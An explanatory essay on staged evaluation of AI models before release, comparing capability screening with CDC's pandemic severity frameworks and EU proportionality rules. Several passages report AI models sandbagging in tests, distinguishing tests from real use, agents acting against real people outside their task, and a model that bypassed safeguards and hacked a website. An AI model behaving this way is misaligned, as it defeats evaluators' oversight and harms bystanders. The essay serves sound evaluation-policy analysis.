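# Staged evaluation of AI systems before deployment when early data are sparse

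## The problem of judging an AI system before the evidence is in

Staged evaluation assesses an AI system in successive steps, each of which draws on more or better evidence than the last and settles some decision about the system. A company might run a few quick tests while a model is still in training to decide how tightly to guard it, then spend some weeks on harder tests before deciding who may use it and for what. Developers and regulators are interested in staged evaluation because they have to make decisions early. On the day a company finishes a new model, few people have tested it and the public has never used it. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, over 100 independent experts say this creates an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed in the meantime.

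### Risk, and the part of it that tests reach

Safety engineers mean something fairly exact by risk. It combines likelihood, which is how probable it is that a harm occurs, with severity, which is how bad the harm is if it does. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, take this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to safety standards. They prefer it to the broader definition in general management standards, where risk is any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives and can include good luck. For a harm that can happen many times, such as a computer break-in, a crude version fits on one line:

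$$R = n \times p \times L$$

In the formula *R = npL*, *R* is the expected harm in a year, *n* is the number of attempts, *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *L* is the damage per success. *L* is a severity parameter, like deaths per case of a disease, and nobody can measure it directly until harm occurs. The formula leaves out a good deal. For example, it gives the same *R* to a million petty frauds and to one catastrophe of equal total damage, which most people would not regard as the same problem. But it is good enough to show which factor a test is relevant to.

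Pre-deployment evaluation, or testing a model before release, mostly bears on *p*. Testers may ask the model a fixed set of questions (a benchmark), have people look for its weaknesses (red-teaming), give it a long task in a simulated environment, or compare how well beginners do with and without its help. Most of these tests measure capability, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that what a model can do is not the same as the risk it poses. A capability score is a proxy for a quantity that nobody can yet measure. DualChem is a recent example. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale AI built this set of 600 chemistry questions with a US government institute to gauge how much models help with work that could be used for good or harm, and the best of roughly 30 models reached about 67% accuracy. That figure cannot be converted into a number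 of casualties.

El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, distinguish risk assessment from evaluation. Risk assessment identifies the possible harms, their likelihood and severity, and what an organisation will tolerate. Evaluation tests by experiment whether failures occur, how often and under what conditions. Without the risk assessment, nobody can tell from a test score whether there is reason for concern.

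### Who tests, and what the results decide

Developers test their own models, and government institutes also test some of them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), created in November 2023, gets models before release under voluntary agreements. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it has no legal power to compel a company to share anything. This weakness matters in practice. In October 2026, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express, a British minister had to confirm that AISI was testing the latest models, a month after reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new ones from British testers pending a US review. The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the institute behind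 DualChem. Outside evaluators do the remaining testing, and their independence varies. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope, and in some cases could veto the publication of bad results.

Developers use evaluation results to decide whether to add protections, restrict access, delay a release or investigate further. Many have written policies that link results to these decisions. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), this practice became institutionalised at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated such policies. Most of the policies are based on capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that reduce misuse or unauthorised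 action, such as refusals, monitoring, access limits and security. Some developers withhold release or halt development when a system crosses a threshold, while others require a particular set of protections at each threshold.

Whether a model tests above or below a threshold depends partly on the quality of elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and further training that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. Poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe, and Ziosi and colleagues note that tests may allow a model less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than its eventual users will have. Models can also underperform in tests, a pattern that researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use. A success is therefore stronger evidence than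 a failure, because a model that fails to break into a network in a test might succeed with better tools or more computing time.

### Why early data are sparse

Competition keeps the time before release short, because a developer that delays for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. Governments have not secured much more time. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), provides for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the US government access to the models with the most advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them.

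Hard, realistic tests are also few, because they take so long to build. AISI's Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do. Once built, the test was cheap to run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

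Running a test again costs a couple of hundred dollars, but building a new one takes months. A test that takes five months to build can't be finished in 30 days, so testers must build their hardest tests before they see the model and guess how hard to make them, which AISI underestimated.

Repeating a test that is easy to run can also mislead. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the newer model succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and its predecessor in 11 of 11. All 23 runs took place on one small network, where a setup error had put both models further inside than AISI intended. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, cloud services or real users. More runs on the same setup would repeat the error and would not show how the models perform on a network that people are monitoring.

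Making evaluations more realistic also creates dangers. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which the institute gave AI agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access to act against real people outside their task. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and could resume most of its evaluation work only at the end of September 2026.

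Finally, the harms of most concern have rarely or never happened. Many public databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports, and Ziosi and colleagues caution that the databases may hold the events that drew the most attention rather than the most probable or most severe ones. Records of cyber harm are beginning to accumulate, some from before release. An AFP report, published in The Straits Times as *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, mentions an OpenAI model that bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website. But in April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues found no relevant historical data on loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. The incidents of the following summer provide little basis for estimating the damage from a large one.

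### Two kinds of ignorance

Suppose a model breaks into a simulated network in 3 runs out of 12. Its true success rate on that network may be a quarter, a tenth, or a half. The rate is under-sampled, and the testers know how to fix that. Another hundred runs would narrow the range considerably.

The damage from a real break-in by this model would depend on who the victim is, what the victim stored, how soon anyone notices and what the attacker wanted. The simulated network contains none of these things, so a thousand more runs would not improve the estimate. Damage per incident (*L*) is unobservable before release, whereas the success rate (*p*) is only under-sampled. The difference matters because work on *p* can look like progress on the whole problem. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* lies between 0.1 and 0.5 and *L* between £10,000 and £100 million. For a fixed number of attempts, the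 highest and lowest estimates of overall risk (*R*) then differ by a factor of 50,000. Measuring *p* perfectly would only reduce that factor to 10,000.

Likelihood is partly under-sampled and partly, like severity, unobservable before release. It depends on the number of attempts, *n*, and nobody can count attempts to misuse a model that nobody outside the company can use. It also depends on the success rate, *p*, which is under-sampled on the test network and not sampled at all against real organisations with staff on watch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world.

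A quantity that cannot be observed can still be estimated. Human attackers have broken into networks for decades, and the cost of those break-ins gives a starting value for *L*. Ziosi and colleagues describe modelling work of this sort, which splits an attack into steps, sets a baseline for each step without AI, and uses benchmark scores to estimate how far an AI model shifts that baseline. The estimate is only as reliable as the assumed link between the benchmark and the step, and a larger benchmark does not test that link.

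### What a staged scheme consists of

For each stage, a scheme has to specify the evidence that counts, the scale for judging it, the decision that the verdict permits, and the rule for moving to the next stage or back to an earlier one. Executive Order 14409 is a useful example. Its evidence is a classified benchmark of cyber ability. Its scale has two values, since the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The decision is whether to seek the 30 days of government access. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance, and its text contains no rule for what happens next if something alarming turns up in those 30 days. The detailed framework may contain one, but the White House had not released it as of September 2026, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

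In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside body in a position to catch a mistake. The objection is stronger for staged evaluation, because a model that the first stage wrongly clears may never be examined again.

The scale needs to suit the evidence. A handful of tests may support a rating of "moderate" or "high" even when they can't support a number. A scale with a cut-off also needs a rule for how close a model may come to it. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies should include a safety margin to cover weak elicitation, later improvements to the model and safeguards that people evade. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often omit this margin.

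It is easy to overlook whether a release can be reversed. In ordinary risk management, a developer that finds a risk unacceptable adds protections and reassesses until the risk is acceptable, or halts the release. After release, it can still withdraw the product. A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, so the decision to release it is final.

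### Four views and two questions

Some argue that evaluators should make a coarse assessment as soon as they have any data and replace it with a finer one as data accumulate, much as health agencies do in a pandemic. Others would give every system a cheap screening test, clear those that are plainly below a capability threshold, and keep the expensive tests for the rest. A more cautious approach is to treat a system as above the threshold until the evidence rules that out, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability in August 2026. Advocates of staged access would expand the range of users and uses step by step and learn from what happens at each step. Several developers combine these approaches.

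The three approaches differ first in how much they expect a few tests to show. Screening is worth doing only if a poor score on a cheap test is good evidence that a model is harmless. Provisional classification, which assumes the higher danger, appeals to people who doubt that it is. Coarse-then-fine assessment falls between the two because it needs the early verdict to be only roughly right.

The other dispute is over how to judge severity before any harm has occurred. More tests before release will refine an estimate of *p*, but a scheme that waits for better data also needs a source of better data on *L*. Under staged access, these data come from small harms among a small number of users, which works for harms that start small.

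## A coarse judgement first, refined as data arrive

If a scale is finer than its data can support, the extra points mostly record noise. Epidemiologists face this problem whenever a new strain of influenza starts to spread, because officials want to know how severe it will be while there are still only hundreds of cases. In 2013 a team at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) proposed sorting a pandemic into broad bands in its first weeks and scoring it on a finer scale once there are enough data. CDC later adopted the proposal as its Pandemic Severity Assessment Framework. The framework, which grew out of a mistake, is the most explicit model of coarse-then-fine assessment.

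### Why one ratio was not enough

CDC's earlier tool, the Pandemic Severity Index of 2007, graded a pandemic by its case-fatality ratio, the share of people with the disease who die of it. The planners assumed that 30% of Americans would fall ill, so only the ratio had to be measured. *Community Mitigation Guidelines to Prevent Pandemic Influenza* (Qualls, Levitt and colleagues, 2017) describes how CDC's advice changed after a new H1N1 strain appeared in California in April 2009. By 1 May CDC had reports of 141 confirmed cases and one death, and of deaths among healthy young adults in Mexico. It advised communities with confirmed cases to consider closing their schools. By 5 May it had 403 cases, with low rates of hospitalisation and death, and it announced that schools did not need to close. Some health departments then had trouble explaining the change to communities that had already closed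 schools or were about to.

The early ratio was too high because seriously ill people go to hospital and are tested, while people with a mild fever stay at home and are never counted in the denominator. Reed, Biggerstaff and colleagues (2013), in *Novel Framework for Assessing Epidemiologic Effects of Influenza Epidemics and Pandemics*, list other problems with relying on this ratio. Deaths can come weeks after the illness begins, so an accurate figure is not available until late. A single ratio hides differences between groups such as children and the elderly. It also leaves out the strain on hospitals, schools and workplaces, which depends on how many people fall ill as well as how many die.

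### Two bands, then a finer scale

Reed and colleagues searched the literature from 1918 onwards for indicators of transmissibility (how easily the virus spreads) and clinical severity (how ill it makes the people it infects). For the initial assessment they chose eight indicators of transmissibility and five of severity, and sorted each into a low-to-moderate or a moderate-to-high band. For example, a virus goes into the upper band for transmissibility if more than 20% of a patient's household catch it. The severity cut-offs are 1% for the case-fatality ratio, 10% for the share of cases who go to hospital, and 10% for the ratio of deaths to hospital admissions. The other two severity indicators are genetic markers of virulence and experiments on animals.

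Two bands on each axis make four quadrants. In quadrant A, the pandemic looks like ordinary seasonal influenza. In B, it is no more severe but spreads more easily, so officials may try to slow it and prepare for absences from schools and workplaces. In C, it spreads like seasonal influenza but is more severe, and in D, it is more severe and also spreads more easily. For C and D, Reed and colleagues suggest early treatment for everyone who is ill and measures to reduce spread.

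The strongest argument for such a crude scheme is that the decisions it informs are crude too, such as whether to recommend closing schools. A US task force that Qualls and colleagues cite recommended closing schools pre-emptively in a severe pandemic, but found too little evidence to say whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks in a mild or moderate one. An official therefore mainly needs to know whether the pandemic is severe. A fatality ratio to two decimal places would rarely change the decision, and waiting for it could delay closures past the weeks when they do the most good.

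The bands are wide. In CDC's planning scenarios, quadrant A corresponds to about 17,000 American deaths and quadrant D to 1.4 million if nobody intervenes. Quadrant B has two scenarios, one with 35,000 deaths and one with 86,000, and the initial assessment can't distinguish between them.

The refined assessment is meant to separate cases like those. It uses a five-point scale for transmissibility and a seven-point scale for clinical severity, where past values have varied more. Officials score every available indicator and take the median on each scale. For 2009 the final severity indicators were a case-fatality ratio of 0.02%, a hospitalisation ratio of about 0.5% and a ratio of deaths to hospital admissions of 4.7%, each of which scores 2. (The paper prints the hospitalisation ratio as 0.05%, but that would score 1, and dividing 0.02% by 4.7% gives roughly 0.4%.) All four transmissibility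 indicators score 3, including a reproductive number of 1.4, which means each case would infect 1.4 others in a population with no immunity. The 2009 pandemic therefore scores 2 for severity and 3 for transmissibility, whereas the 1918 pandemic is at the top of both scales.

More data also let officials assess each age group separately. In 2009 under-18s scored 5 for transmissibility and 1 for severity, while over-65s scored 2 and 4. Few older people caught the virus, but it was far more dangerous to those who did, which the overall severity score of 2 does not show.

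The framework has no fixed date for moving from one scale to the other. Qualls and colleagues expect data to be limited for the first three or four weeks and a refined assessment to take four to eight weeks or longer, although in 2009 the national surveillance system had enough data within 12 days. Even the initial assessment requires "a sufficient number of human cases", according to CDC's *Pandemic Influenza Plan*, which leaves the timing to judgement.

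### Correcting the scale for a known bias

The most useful idea in the framework is easy to miss in its tables. In the first few weeks of the 2009 pandemic, confirmed cases reported to CDC gave a crude fatality ratio of 0.3%. After adjusting for the mild cases that nobody had detected, epidemiologists concluded that this was about ten times too high. On the seven-point scale, 0.3% scores 5, which would have made the 2009 virus deadlier per case than the strain of 1957, which killed roughly 70,000 Americans. The final figure of 0.02% scores 2. (The gap is nearer fifteenfold than tenfold, but 0.03% would score 2 as well.)

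Reed and colleagues therefore allowed for this error when setting the initial scale. The midpoint of the refined scale for fatality is around 0.1%, and they set the initial cut-off ten times higher, at 1%. An early reading of 0.3% then falls, correctly, in the lower band. With a cut-off of 0.1%, it would have fallen in the upper band, and the coarse judgement would have been wrong for the same reason as the fine one. A coarse scale tolerates scatter in the data but doesn't protect against a bias that pushes every reading the same way.

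This demonstrates the method but doesn't test it, because the tenfold factor itself came from 2009. The adjustment can also understate severity. If doctors detect nearly all cases of a future strain from the start and its true fatality ratio is 0.8%, the refined scale rates it 6 out of 7, but the initial scale puts it in the lower band. Reed and colleagues accept that changes in testing or in how readily people see a doctor may require a new adjustment. They also leave out the delay between illness and death, which biases the early ratio downwards, because they judge it less important for influenza than the missing mild cases.

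The correction doesn't remove the need for a reasonable number of cases, either. Reed and colleagues apply the 1% cut-off to the "upper boundary" of the fatality ratio. If that means the top of a 95% confidence interval, then one death in 141 cases, which is what CDC had on 1 May 2009, gives an upper boundary of almost 4%, which counts as moderate-to-high severity. Three deaths in 1,000 cases would give about 0.9%, just inside the lower band. So the framework would probably have supported the same advice on schools that CDC gave on 1 May and then withdrew. That seems acceptable for a closure that officials can reverse in days, but it would be harder to accept if the first decision were permanent.

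### The COVID-19 rating of April 2020

COVID-19 was a test of the scale on a disease that had not been used to set it. *Assessing the severity of COVID-19* (Freitas, Napimoga and Donalisio, 2020) scored the disease from Chinese case data up to 11 February and some figures from other countries up to early March. The three were academics in Brazil, so this was not an official CDC assessment. They gave COVID-19 5 out of 5 for transmissibility and between 4 and 7 out of 7 for severity, and compared it with the 1918 influenza.

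This broad judgement proved correct, and the comparison with 1918 was much more accurate than one with 2009 would have been. Reported deaths worldwide eventually passed seven million, with estimates of the true toll several times higher. By March 2023, about 1% of people with confirmed cases had died.

The finer scale contributed little to that success. Freitas and colleagues had used it on early data, which the framework advises against, and the crude Chinese fatality ratio varied widely by period. It was about 15% for cases up to 10 January, 5.7% for the next ten days, 1.9% for the rest of the month and 0.8% in February, although some of the February patients may still have been in hospital. The first three figures all score 7, the highest score, which covers everything above 1%. Scores of 4 came from health workers and from one hospital in Wuhan. A range of 4 to 7 covers the whole upper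 half of the scale, so it conveyed almost nothing beyond the initial scale's "moderate to high", which covers roughly the same range.

In the same data, a correction borrowed from another outbreak gives a misleading result for South Korea. The country was testing widely and had recorded 28 deaths among 4,812 confirmed cases, a ratio of 0.6% with an upper bound of 0.8%, which counts as low-to-moderate severity on the initial scale. This would have been the most misleading verdict, even though South Korea had some of the best data, because the cut-off allows for missed mild cases and South Korea was not missing them to the same extent. Other indicators would have corrected the error. Among three groups of Chinese hospital patients whose illness had ended, between 11% and 26% had died, all above the 10% cut-off. This is a good reason to use several indicators that do not share the same bias.

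The rating came too late to guide the first decisions. *Assessing the severity of COVID-19* appeared on 6 April, nearly eight weeks after most of its data ended and almost four weeks after the World Health Organization (WHO) called the outbreak a pandemic.

### Modelling the bias instead

A statistician might object that bands throw information away, and that it would be better to model the errors and report an estimate with its uncertainty. Presanis, Pebody and colleagues (2014), in *Synthesising evidence to estimate pandemic (2009) A/H1N1 influenza severity in 2009–2011*, did this for England. They treated each count of observed cases as a random draw from the true number, with an unknown chance of detection at each level of severity, and combined blood surveys, hospital records and death reports in one model. The fatality risk per infection is then a product of steps:

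$$P(\text{death}\mid\text{infection}) = P(\text{death}\mid\text{hospital}) \times P(\text{hospital}\mid\text{symptoms}) \times P(\text{symptoms}\mid\text{infection})$$

Where several sources are available, this is clearly the better method. But it needs prior information about detection, and for the first two waves the English analysis drew on surveys of antibodies in blood, which take time to collect. Careful modelling of one pandemic can also help correct a quick judgement of the next. Reed and colleagues took their adjusted figures for 2009 partly from an earlier model of this kind for the United States.

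There is a deeper reason why severity lags behind transmissibility, even when cases are plentiful. Early in an outbreak the number of people who visit a clinic grows roughly as

$$C(t) = p_C \, I_0 \, e^{rt}$$

where *p<sub>C</sub>* is the share of infections that lead to a clinic visit, *I<sub>0</sub>* is the number of infections at the start and *r* is the growth rate. Anyone can read *r* off the curve and estimate transmissibility from it. But the curve fixes only the product of *p<sub>C</sub>* and *I<sub>0</sub>*, so a small outbreak of a nasty virus looks the same as a large outbreak of a mild one. Riley, Ben-Nun and colleagues (2015), in *Early Characterization of the Severity and Transmissibility of Pandemic Influenza*, found this pattern in simulated outbreaks. During exponential growth they could estimate transmissibility, with wide error, but not *p<sub>C</sub>*, which they use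 as their measure of severity. They could estimate both well once growth began to slow, which happened before the peak, because the slowdown shows how much of the population the virus has already reached.

### Scoring a virus before it spreads

CDC's *Pandemic Severity Assessment Framework (PSAF)* is for a virus that is already making people ill and spreading steadily from person to person. For viruses that circulate in animals and have infected few people or none, CDC has the separate Influenza Risk Assessment Tool (IRAT), which relies on experts' scored opinions.

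*Development of Framework for Assessing Influenza Virus Pandemic Risk* (Trock, Burke and Cox, 2015) describes the method. Experts judge how likely a virus is to start spreading steadily among people (emergence) and how much harm it would do if it did (impact). They use written definitions to score ten elements from 1 to 10, including human infections so far, spread between laboratory animals, existing immunity in the population and the severity of the disease. For treatment, a virus scores 1 to 3 if it has no clinically relevant resistance to approved antiviral drugs, and 8 to 10 if it resists one or more drugs in the main class.

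The weights come from a ranking. A panel of 29 experts ranked the ten elements by importance, once for each question, and a standard formula turns rank *k* out of *K* into a weight:

$$W_k = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=k}^{K}\frac{1}{i}$$

With ten elements, the first gets a weight of 0.29, the second 0.19 and the third 0.14, so the top three carry 63% of the total. The virus's score is the weighted sum across the elements. The elements are ranked differently for emergence and impact, so the same evidence can order two viruses differently. An H5N1 bird influenza scored 5.2 for emergence and 6.6 for impact, while an H3N2 variant from pigs scored 6.6 and 5.4, so the pig virus looked more likely to spread but less harmful if it did.

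*Use of Influenza Risk Assessment Tool for Prepandemic Preparedness* (Burke and Trock, 2018) describes some safeguards against individual bias. Each expert scores at most three elements of a virus and gives reasons, a confidence rating, and the lowest and highest scores they would accept from a colleague. When scores differ widely, the organisers circulate the reasons without names and invite everyone to reconsider. Experts using a similar WHO tool rate their confidence from 1 (judgement alone) to 5 (reliable datasets), according to *Pandemic risk characterisation of zoonotic influenza A viruses*. These ratings help a reader distinguish a moderate score based on good evidence from one that is mostly a guess.

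When experts first used the tool to score the H7N9 bird influenza in April 2013, nobody had results on spread between laboratory animals, the second most important element for emergence. Trock and colleagues list that element at 1, the lowest possible score, so the missing test was treated like a reassuring result. The emergence score was 5.2. A month later, after preliminary results had arrived, the element rose to 7 and the emergence score to 6.2.

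Burke and Trock describe a better way to handle this. Decision-makers saw the total score with the missing element, animal transmission, set to 1, 7 or 10. For emergence, the totals were 5.2, 6.4 and 7.0. For impact, they ranged only from 7.1 to 7.5, because animal transmission carries little weight there. Experts extrapolated the 7 from how the virus binds to human cells and from its known ability to infect people, and it matched the score that experts gave after seeing the preliminary data. This is only one success, and experts supplied both numbers, so it is weak evidence that such extrapolations are accurate.

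Better data can also lower a score. Experts lowered the H3N2 variant's impact score from 5.4 to 4.5, even though the number of people infected had risen from 12 to 321 since they first scored it. Studies had found that many adults already had antibodies against it.

CDC states that the tool cannot predict the next pandemic and does not measure risk precisely, and Trock and colleagues worry that its decimals suggest a precision it lacks. It helps rank viruses for vaccine work, but only as one input. When the US government chose an H5N1 strain for its vaccine stockpile, it passed over higher-scoring strains, partly because of production deadlines and contracts.

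### From viruses to AI models

Applying these methods to AI is an argument by analogy, not established practice, but parts of the analogy are strong. Decisions about a new model are often as coarse as decisions about schools: release it, restrict it or hold it back. Two bands may be enough to choose between them. Separate axes for likelihood and severity would also distinguish between the petty frauds and the catastrophe that *R = npL* treats alike. A model that makes petty fraud easier belongs in the equivalent of quadrant B, where monitoring and quick bans may suffice. A model that could, in rare cases, help someone build a weapon with disastrous results belongs in C, which calls for tight access and strong security.

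The analogy with the pandemic framework fails on the severity axis, because a developer has no cases to plot there before release. Incident reports may supply them later, if someone monitors the reports in phases as use spreads, but they would raise the problem that Riley and colleagues met. The share of incidents that gets reported is unknown, so ten reported break-ins may be all that occurred or only one in every hundred.

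IRAT is therefore the closer parallel. A panel could estimate how likely each new model is to cause serious harm outside the laboratory, and how bad that harm would be. It could score test results, the strength of safeguards, the readiness of defenders and the breadth of access, and show a missing test result as a range, so that an untested ability at least isn't mistaken for a harmless one. But IRAT also relies on harm data. Its most important element for emergence is human infection, and its severity score draws on illness the virus has caused in people or animals. Its experts also know a fair amount about how a virus's biology relates to disease. An AI panel would have to estimate severity from proxies and comparable past harms, with much less knowledge of how those proxies relate to harm.

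Trock and colleagues also require the elements to be independent of each other and not to measure the same thing twice. AI benchmarks would often fail this requirement, because a model that does well on one coding test tends to do well on others. Including ten such tests might amount to counting one element ten times.

Taking the median could go wrong in the opposite way. It suits the pandemic framework because fatality and hospitalisation ratios are imperfect measures of the same severity, so an outlier is probably an error. Tests of hacking, chemistry and persuasion measure different abilities. If a model scores 7 on hacking and 2 on the other two, the median is 2, and the verdict doesn't reflect the one result that matters. An AI scheme would need to give a separate verdict for each kind of harm and take medians only across tests of the same ability.

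Correcting for bias is harder still. Reed and colleagues could move their cut-off because they knew which way the early data erred. Early AI tests can err in either direction, since weak elicitation understates ability and simplified tasks overstate it. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of its test runs, but poor prompting may have cut its success rate to a third, and the lack of human defenders on the test network may have doubled it. The true rate could then be anywhere from 5% to 30%. If the cut-off is 20%, the testers can't tell which band the model belongs in, and moving the cut-off won't help unless they know which error is larger. With errors of that size, they could place a model in the lower band only if it scored below about 7%, and in the upper band only if it scored above 40%.

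Developers could reduce the first of those errors before release by keeping the quick early scores of past models and comparing them with what the same models achieved after weeks of careful elicitation. This would give them a correction factor much like the one from 2009. It might not apply to a new kind of model, just as the influenza correction did not apply to South Korea's COVID-19 data, and it would not account for models that deliberately underperform in both rounds. The error from simplified tasks is harder to reduce, because measuring it requires comparing test results with what models do against real, defended targets, and most of that evidence comes only after release.

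## Cheap screening tests first, deeper tests only where needed

Few developers could spend weeks on careful elicitation for every model they train, and for many models the effort would be wasted. Advocates of screening would therefore reserve it for models that a cheap first test does not clear. In the influenza framework, officials eventually score every pandemic on the finer scale, but under a screening scheme most models would never reach the second stage. Skipping it saves money but could miss risks that the deeper tests would have found.

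### Suitable, necessary and balanced

The most developed case for screening starts from European Union law. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society. But EU law also requires a regulator's demands to be proportionate to their purpose. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply this requirement to tests of AI models in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, published in *Science* in February. The article grew out of workshops at the European Commission's AI Office, where several of them work.

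A proportionate evaluation has to be suitable, necessary and balanced. It is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk it is meant to assess. Mougan and colleagues suggest checking whether its conditions are realistic, whether it can detect meaningful differences in performance, whether it relates to a specific way harm could occur, and whether the measurement is sound. Even a realistic test would fail the second check if every model scored 100% on it.

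An evaluation is necessary if no other evaluation provides at least as much information for a lower burden. The burden includes the cost of building the test and the cost of running it. It also includes intrusion, such as demanding access to sensitive parts of a model or interrupting a service. If *v* is the information an evaluation provides and *b* is its burden, then evaluation *e* is necessary when there is no alternative *e′* for which

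$$v(e') \ge v(e) \quad \text{and} \quad b(e') < b(e)$$

Evaluations can be plotted on a graph of effectiveness against burden. Each testing method is a curve, because testers can run the same method with more samples or better tools. An evaluation is on the frontier if no other is more effective for the same burden or less. Evaluations inside the frontier are poor choices, and those below a minimum level of effectiveness are unsuitable, even if they impose almost no burden. To balance the two, testers choose a point on the frontier where the burden does not clearly outweigh the information.

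Nobody can draw this graph accurately yet, because one test may be more realistic and another more statistically reliable, and there is no agreed way to weigh realism against reliability. Mougan and colleagues accept that the comparison needs several measures and, where the evidence is insufficient, a value judgement. For now, the frontier is useful for organising an argument about which test to require.

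When weighing the burden, they would also consider the developer's size and how far it caused its own difficulties. The second factor seems fair, since a company that leaves only a week for testing can hardly object that a longer evaluation would delay its launch. Size is harder to justify, because a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's. They answer that EU law also contains a precautionary principle, which gives considerable weight to testing until the evaluators are confident in their estimate of the risk.

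### Why a failure is more informative than a success

Mougan and colleagues suggest beginning with methods such as multiple-choice questions, because a model that clearly fails a simplified task is unlikely to manage the real one. Success on the simplified task is weaker evidence than failure, since the simplification may have removed the hard part.

Suppose a screen flags 95% of the models that are above a threshold, which is its sensitivity, and clears 60% of those below it, which is its specificity. (Mougan and colleagues use "sensitive" differently, for a test that picks up changes in performance.) Bayes' theorem then gives the odds that a model is above the threshold:

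$$\text{odds if cleared} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{1-\text{sensitivity}}{\text{specificity}}$$

$$\text{odds if flagged} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{specificity}}$$

With these figures, clearing a model divides the odds that it is dangerous by 12, while flagging it multiplies them by only about 2.4. If a model starts with a 10% chance of being dangerous, that chance falls below 1% if the test clears it and rises to 21% if the test flags it. A flagged model is still probably harmless, so the natural response is to run a better test.

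This works only if the model fails because it lacks the ability. A model can also fail because the testers prompted it badly or because it recognised the test and held back. METR, a research organisation that evaluates models for dangerous abilities, sets a demanding standard for full evaluations in its template policy, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*. Under that standard, failing a task is strong evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the model still fails after the kind of effort a malicious actor with complete access might make, which could include further training, better tools and several copies of the model working together.

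All of that costs money, which creates a problem for cheap screens. A failure is still informative if the screen is cheap because its tasks are simple, but much less so if it is cheap because nobody tried very hard to get the model to succeed.

### Three rungs of a cyber test

Mougan and colleagues illustrate their approach with a malicious actor who uses an AI model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three existing ways to test for this, each of which has a model work on tasks step by step in a controlled environment.

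HonestCyberEval is the cheapest test. It is self-contained and uses a simple retry loop, so it cost little to set up and run. Testers insert flaws into a program and show the model the sections of code that contain them, so the test measures what a model can do once it knows where to look. A model that fails with this much help is unlikely to succeed when it has to search a large program unaided, but a model that passes may still be unable to find the flaws itself.

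BountyBench more closely matches the conditions security experts work in. Its tasks cover more of the attack process, so scores are less likely to bunch near zero or the maximum, and testers can see where a model goes wrong. But testers have to set up and coordinate several systems and pay for more computing.

CyberGym tests the whole process, from discovering a flaw to exploiting it, on a larger and more varied set of vulnerabilities. The larger number makes its results more statistically reliable. Mougan and colleagues judge it to be the most expensive of the three, though they rank the costs without giving figures.

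A regulator might require HonestCyberEval by default, and BountyBench or CyberGym if there were signs of higher risk. In general, under this proposal, evaluators would move to a harder test when an easy one is inconclusive, when a model scores too well for the test to measure it, or when the results suggest more danger. The proposal sets no cut-off score for moving to the next test, on the view that the choice depends on everything known about the model and its use. That is reasonable in an article, but a regulator would eventually have to pick a cut-off. A low one would miss fewer dangerous models but send more harmless ones on to the expensive tests.

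HonestCyberEval is a good screen because its task is a simplified version of the dangerous one. Any model that can find and exploit a flaw alone should be able to exploit one when shown where it is. Multiple-choice questions are less closely tied to harm, since answering them is not a step in building a weapon or breaking into a network. Even HonestCyberEval covers only one route to harm. Mougan and colleagues point out that none of the three methods tests for code-breaking, for example, so a model that fails all of them could still be dangerous in another way.

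### Screening in rules and company policies

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses screening tests more cautiously. Under Measure 1.2 of its safety chapter (on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page), companies run "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's life. These can be automated and need not meet the code's standards for full evaluations. Companies choose when to run them, for example at certain dates, amounts of training compute or stages of development, or when a model gains new users or tools. If the results are worrying, the company tests more widely or deeply, or begins a full risk assessment.

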